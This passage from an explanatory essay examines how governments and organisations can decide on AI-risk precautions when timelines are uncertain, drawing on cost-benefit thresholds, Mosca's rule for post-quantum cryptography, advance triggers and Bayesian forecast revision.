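Good calibration on other subjects doesn't guarantee good calibration on AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. The study found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened across 12 subject areas, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential ones.

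A forecaster can reasonably use this record to bring forward dates for checkable achievements in the next few years, especially dates from surveys taken before 2026. It gives much less reason to change estimates of economic growth, and almost none to change the probability of a catastrophe. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

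## Deciding and preparing while the date is unknown

Governments have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone can score most forecasts of extinction. Some critics think governments should ignore those forecasts.

### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement, and that none of these can justify a probability of extinction from AI.

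Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can learn from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Insurers, by contrast, can use past car accidents because choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by only 20%. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid catastrophe by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have seen. AI risk depends on technological progress and on governments, and nobody has a theory of those that would allow a similar estimate.

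A forecaster's track record is weak evidence of skill at estimating tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who states the true probability of every event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around 100 million forecasts for the first forecaster's logarithmic score to be reliably better. This figure assumes that the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. But nobody has 1,000 independent, resolved questions about rare AI disasters, so track records are still weak evidence for forecasts of them.

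The rest of their argument is political. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and should not do so on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this matters especially when a restriction would burden some people more than others, as limits on releasing open AI models would. They have no objection to companies using extinction forecasts, and they support forecasting milestones such as benchmark scores and economic effects. They want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

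Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that citing such probabilities communicates much. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if the estimate were about a thousand times lower. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes a similar confusion in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Inside an AI company, such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but most people hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash.

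### What a refusal implies

The main reply is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number. A precaution is worth its cost if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of the disaster without the precaution, r is the share of that chance the precaution removes, L is the loss and C is the cost. Dividing both sides by rL gives the threshold, p > C/(rL).

A precaution that costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster is worth its expected cost if the probability of the disaster is above 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. A government that accepts these figures and still rejects the precaution is acting as though the probability were below 1%, even if it has never published an estimate.

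The same formula shows when a disagreement about the risk matters. Here one panel puts the chance of the disaster at 0.4% and another at 3%, about the same gap as between superforecasters and AI experts on the risk of extinction.

| Cost of the precaution | Threshold | Worth it at 0.4%? | Worth it at 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.1% | yes | yes |
| $1 billion | 1% | no | yes |
| $10 billion | 10% | no | no |

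Officials need to settle the dispute only for the precaution in the middle row. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies, which help even if the risk is negligible, are an extreme case of the top row. They are right to start with these policies, but a government that adopted only these would reject some precautions that both panels support.

One reader of their essay replied that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. Another pointed out that officials need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single probability of doom doesn't show. This is a good criticism of how people use these numbers, and forecasters could answer it by giving two conditional forecasts, one with the policy and one without.

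Officials also use rough probabilities for other risks. The philosopher Huw Price points out in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that cost-benefit analysis often has to rely on imprecise and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers had no large statistical trial to support their figure, but the shuttles ultimately had 2 disasters in 135 missions.

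### High stakes and a low bar

Price's main principle is that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In the formula, a loss ten times as large cuts the threshold to a tenth. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. The comparison is loose because nothing in AI development corresponds to a single flight.

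Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on people who dismiss the risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want restrictions. Both positions can follow from a rule Price takes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, which is to consider how bad each kind of error would be. An emergency room admits many healthy people to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack. If missing a heart attack is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary admission, doctors should admit anyone whose chance of having one is above 1 in 101. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court should convict only when it is at least 91% sure.

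The amount of evidence needed to justify a policy depends on what the policy imposes. Requiring companies to report dangerous test results takes less evidence than banning AI development, just as admitting someone to hospital for observation takes less evidence than convicting them of a crime.

Critics object that this reasoning supports any claim with large enough stakes. Suppose a stranger demands $10 and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. The loss is so large that paying seems to follow from the formula, however little you believe the threat. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that people who treat extinction as almost infinitely bad, because it would prevent all future lives, would always have to make preventing it everyone's top priority.

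Price replies that decision-makers have to consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept those estimates as evidence. But Price's reply doesn't depend on knowing whether 3% is a better estimate than 0.4%, only on the danger being more likely than the stranger's magic.

Another reason not to pay the stranger is that the formula requires a precaution to work. The stranger has given no reason to think that paying makes the deaths less likely, so r could be zero or even negative. High stakes lower the probability needed to justify a precaution, but supporters of an AI restriction still have to show that it would reduce the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

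### Mosca's rule

For deciding when to start preparing, the median forecast date matters less than the chance that the event happens before the preparations are finished.

Cryptographers have a simple rule for this, which comes from Michele Mosca. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015), he warned that large quantum computers would break the public-key cryptography then in use, and that systems with long-term secrets needed to switch to other methods even sooner than the rest. The rule compares three periods:

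- x, how long the data must stay secret
- y, how long it takes to replace the old cryptography
- z, how long it will be until someone can break it

An adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them once a method of breaking the encryption exists. Suppose data must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and a method of breaking it will exist in z years. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will come out too early. For example, if x is 10 and y is 5, a message sent just before the replacement is complete must stay secret until year 15, so a break at any time in the next 15 years does harm.

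Nobody knows z, so a planner needs the probability of a break within x + y years. Suppose it is 20%. If the organisation starts a year late, it will send another year's worth of messages with the old cryptography, with about a 20% chance that somebody reads them while they still need to be secret. If keeping a year's messages secret is worth $100 million, the delay has an expected cost of about $20 million. The organisation should start now unless waiting would save more than that.

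A development with a 20% chance of happening within 15 years can have a very late median date. If the hazard rate is constant, the median is 47 years away. The table uses that hazard rate for three hypothetical systems.

| What the system protects | Secret for | Replacement takes | Chance of a harmful break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login codes that expire at once | 0 years | 5 years | 7% |
| Business plans | 10 years | 5 years | 20% |
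| Intelligence files | 30 years | 10 years | 45% |

All three owners could agree on the forecast and still have good reason to start at different times.

Experts expect a break much sooner than this. In the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, which Mosca co-wrote, 26 experts put the chance of a quantum computer that can break current cryptography at 28% to 49% within 10 years and 51% to 70% within 15. Those figures cover only quantum computers, but the rule also applies if the break comes from another source.

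### Cryptography in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Yet they brought forward their own switch to those standards from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

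US agencies had taken a similar position three days earlier. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they also advised businesses to move quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

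Mosca's rule shows why this advice is consistent. If a break comes eight years from now and messages must stay secret for ten years, an organisation that takes five years to switch will have exposed five years of messages, while one that switches in six months will have exposed six months' worth. Neither can protect messages that have already been recorded, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information.

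An executive order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish the switch, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. A system that switches in 2035 and protects data that must stay secret for ten years would be vulnerable to any break before 2045.

Purchases can set an even earlier deadline. The NSA warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). If a machine will stay in service for 15 years and nobody can upgrade it, its owner has to decide when buying it whether it needs quantum-resistant encryption.

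The December announcement gives outsiders little help in estimating z, because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. But for an organisation that must keep secrets for ten years and needs five years to replace its encryption, the announcement was mainly a reason to go faster. It already had reason to start, because the experts' estimates for quantum computers alone had put its risk above 50%.

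The advice to start without a date was also old. In *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World*, Schneier (2015) recommended switching to post-quantum encryption over the next decade or so, although he had estimated that practical quantum computers were 30 to 40 years away. He later added that he no longer stood by that estimate and deferred to the NSA's expertise. An organisation that began planning then could have been well ahead by December 2026, even though the new danger came from AI. It is often easier to prepare for an effect, such as broken encryption, than to guess its cause. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the switch was already under way.

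Rushing also has drawbacks. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, calls panic an expensive way to carry out major upgrades. A replacement can also turn out to be weak. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no system in use was affected. An organisation that can easily change its cryptography again is safer than one that rushes into a permanent choice.

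### Planning for early and late dates

Planners for human-level AI have less to go on than cryptographers, who at least know what the replacement is. Forecasts also differ by decades. The AI Futures Project expects AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027, while answers from LEAP's experts imply an overall median in the late 2050s for a different, broader milestone.

A minister who hears "between 2027 and 2060" may plan for 2060 because it is the most convenient date and some experts find it credible. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, since they may not agree until the event is very close. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939. He could not have predicted that the first one would be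 ready to test in six years, but his warning was still worth acting on.

For each measure, a planner can instead estimate how likely the event is to happen before the measure is ready. This table uses an invented date distribution with a 4% chance of human-level AI within six months, 30% within five years and 50% within twelve years.

| Measure | Ready after | Chance that it is too late |
|---|---|---|
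| Emergency plan for a dangerous model | 6 months | 4% |
| New safety inspectorate | 5 years | 30% |
| Training a generation of specialists | 12 years | 50% |

The inspectorate keeps 70% of the value it would have if it were certain to be ready in time, so it is still the better choice if it would do more than about 1.4 times as much good as a measure that is ready at once. The training programme would have to do twice as much good. Long projects often pass this test, because institutions and professions keep growing for years after they start.

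There is also a good argument for giving early dates more weight than their probability alone suggests. If human-level AI comes soon, few people will have prepared, so each of them may make more difference. With the same 30% chance that the event comes within five years, a measure that helps only in that case is better than one that helps only if the event comes later or never, provided it would do more than 2.3 times as much good when it helps (0.7/0.3). Only some measures will pass that test, and the first few people to work on either kind will usually achieve more than the hundredth. A government or a large funder should therefore pay for both kinds. One person can specialise in either, as long as enough other people work on the other.

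Plans for late dates also have to still work if the world changes. By 2040, governments, leading companies and the kinds of AI in use will probably be different. A safety rule written around the design of today's models may be useless by then, but trained inspectors and a law that regulators can update should keep more of their value.

### Triggers fixed in advance

Some measures are too expensive to start now but would take too long if started at the last moment. For these, a planner can choose a *trigger*, an observable event that automatically starts the measure. The planner should specify what has to happen, who checks whether it has happened, and what they must then do and by what deadline.

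The night before the *Challenger* launch shows why people should agree early on what would make them stop. Six months before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals, had warned of a catastrophe. With below-freezing temperatures forecast for the launch, they argued for hours against going ahead. Thiokol's managers first supported them, then gave way after NASA officials objected, one of whom asked whether they should wait until April. A minimum launch temperature set the previous summer would have left much less to argue about.

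Acting on an early warning sign causes more false alarms, while waiting for a later one leaves less time to prepare. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an AI disaster in the next ten years. Preparing costs $1 billion, and being unprepared for the disaster costs another $20 billion. An early sign would leave enough time to prepare for 98% of disasters, but would also appear in 40% of the cases where no disaster follows. A late sign would appear in only 5% of those cases, but would come too late for half of all disasters.

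| Plan | Expected cost of needless preparation | Expected cost of being unprepared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | $0.70 billion | none | $0.70 billion |
| Wait for the early sign | $0.28 billion | $0.12 billion | $0.40 billion |
| Wait for the late sign | $0.04 billion | $3.00 billion | $3.04 billion |

The table leaves out the $1 billion spent on preparation when a disaster does come, since every plan includes it. Waiting for the early sign is best here. Waiting for the late sign would be better if being unprepared cost less than about $1.7 billion. Preparing now would be better if being unprepared cost more than $70 billion, because even the 2% of disasters that the early sign misses would then be too expensive.

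A planner can also divide the response into stages, taking cheap, easily reversed steps after a weak sign and more expensive ones after a stronger sign. In cryptography, an organisation could have responded to the July attack on HAWK by listing every system that uses vulnerable methods, and to the NSA's December warning by starting to replace them. An organisation that waited for someone to publish a working attack might never act, because whoever finds one may keep it secret.

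False alarms also make people stop listening to later warnings. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes a cryptography researcher who said such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". If the agency issued one every year, each would be weaker evidence of a new danger.

### Revising after a surprise

Surprises that match no trigger still call for a new forecast. The rule for revising one is

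new odds = old odds × (chance of the surprise if the event is near ÷ chance of it if the event is not near)

A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance within five years has odds of 1 to 4. Suppose a new result is four times as likely if the event will happen in that period as if it won't, a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds become even, and the forecast rises to 50%. Moving only to 25% would imply a ratio of 1.3, and jumping to 90% would imply a ratio of 36. Calculating the implied ratio is a useful check on a forecast someone has already changed, as with the traders whose jump on P versus NP implied a ratio of at least 19.

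Forecasters should count each piece of evidence only once. The agencies' statement of 2 December and the companies' statement of 5 December concerned the same discoveries. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20% and treats each statement as four times as likely if a break is near than if it is not. Counting both statements in full would raise the forecast to 80%, while counting the discoveries once would raise it to 50%. The second statement added some detail, which might justify a further small change.

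A forecaster can check whether past revisions kept moving in the same direction, which suggests that each one was too small. If a forecast already reflects all the available evidence, nobody should be able to predict which way it will move next. In 2021, Metaculus forecasters expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. In 2022 they expected it in 2037, and in 2023 they expected it in 2033. Two revisions would go in the same direction half the time by chance, so this is weak evidence that the forecasters revised too little, but a forecaster who finds the same pattern across many questions should make larger revisions.

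Plans should change less often than forecasts. An organisation that starts a programme when the forecast risk passes 20% could agree to stop it only if the risk falls below 10%. It then wouldn't start and stop the programme every month as the forecast moved between 18% and 22%. After a large surprise, the organisation could take the cheap and reversible steps at once and set a date, perhaps a month later, to decide on the rest. If people will be in danger before that date, it should act sooner.
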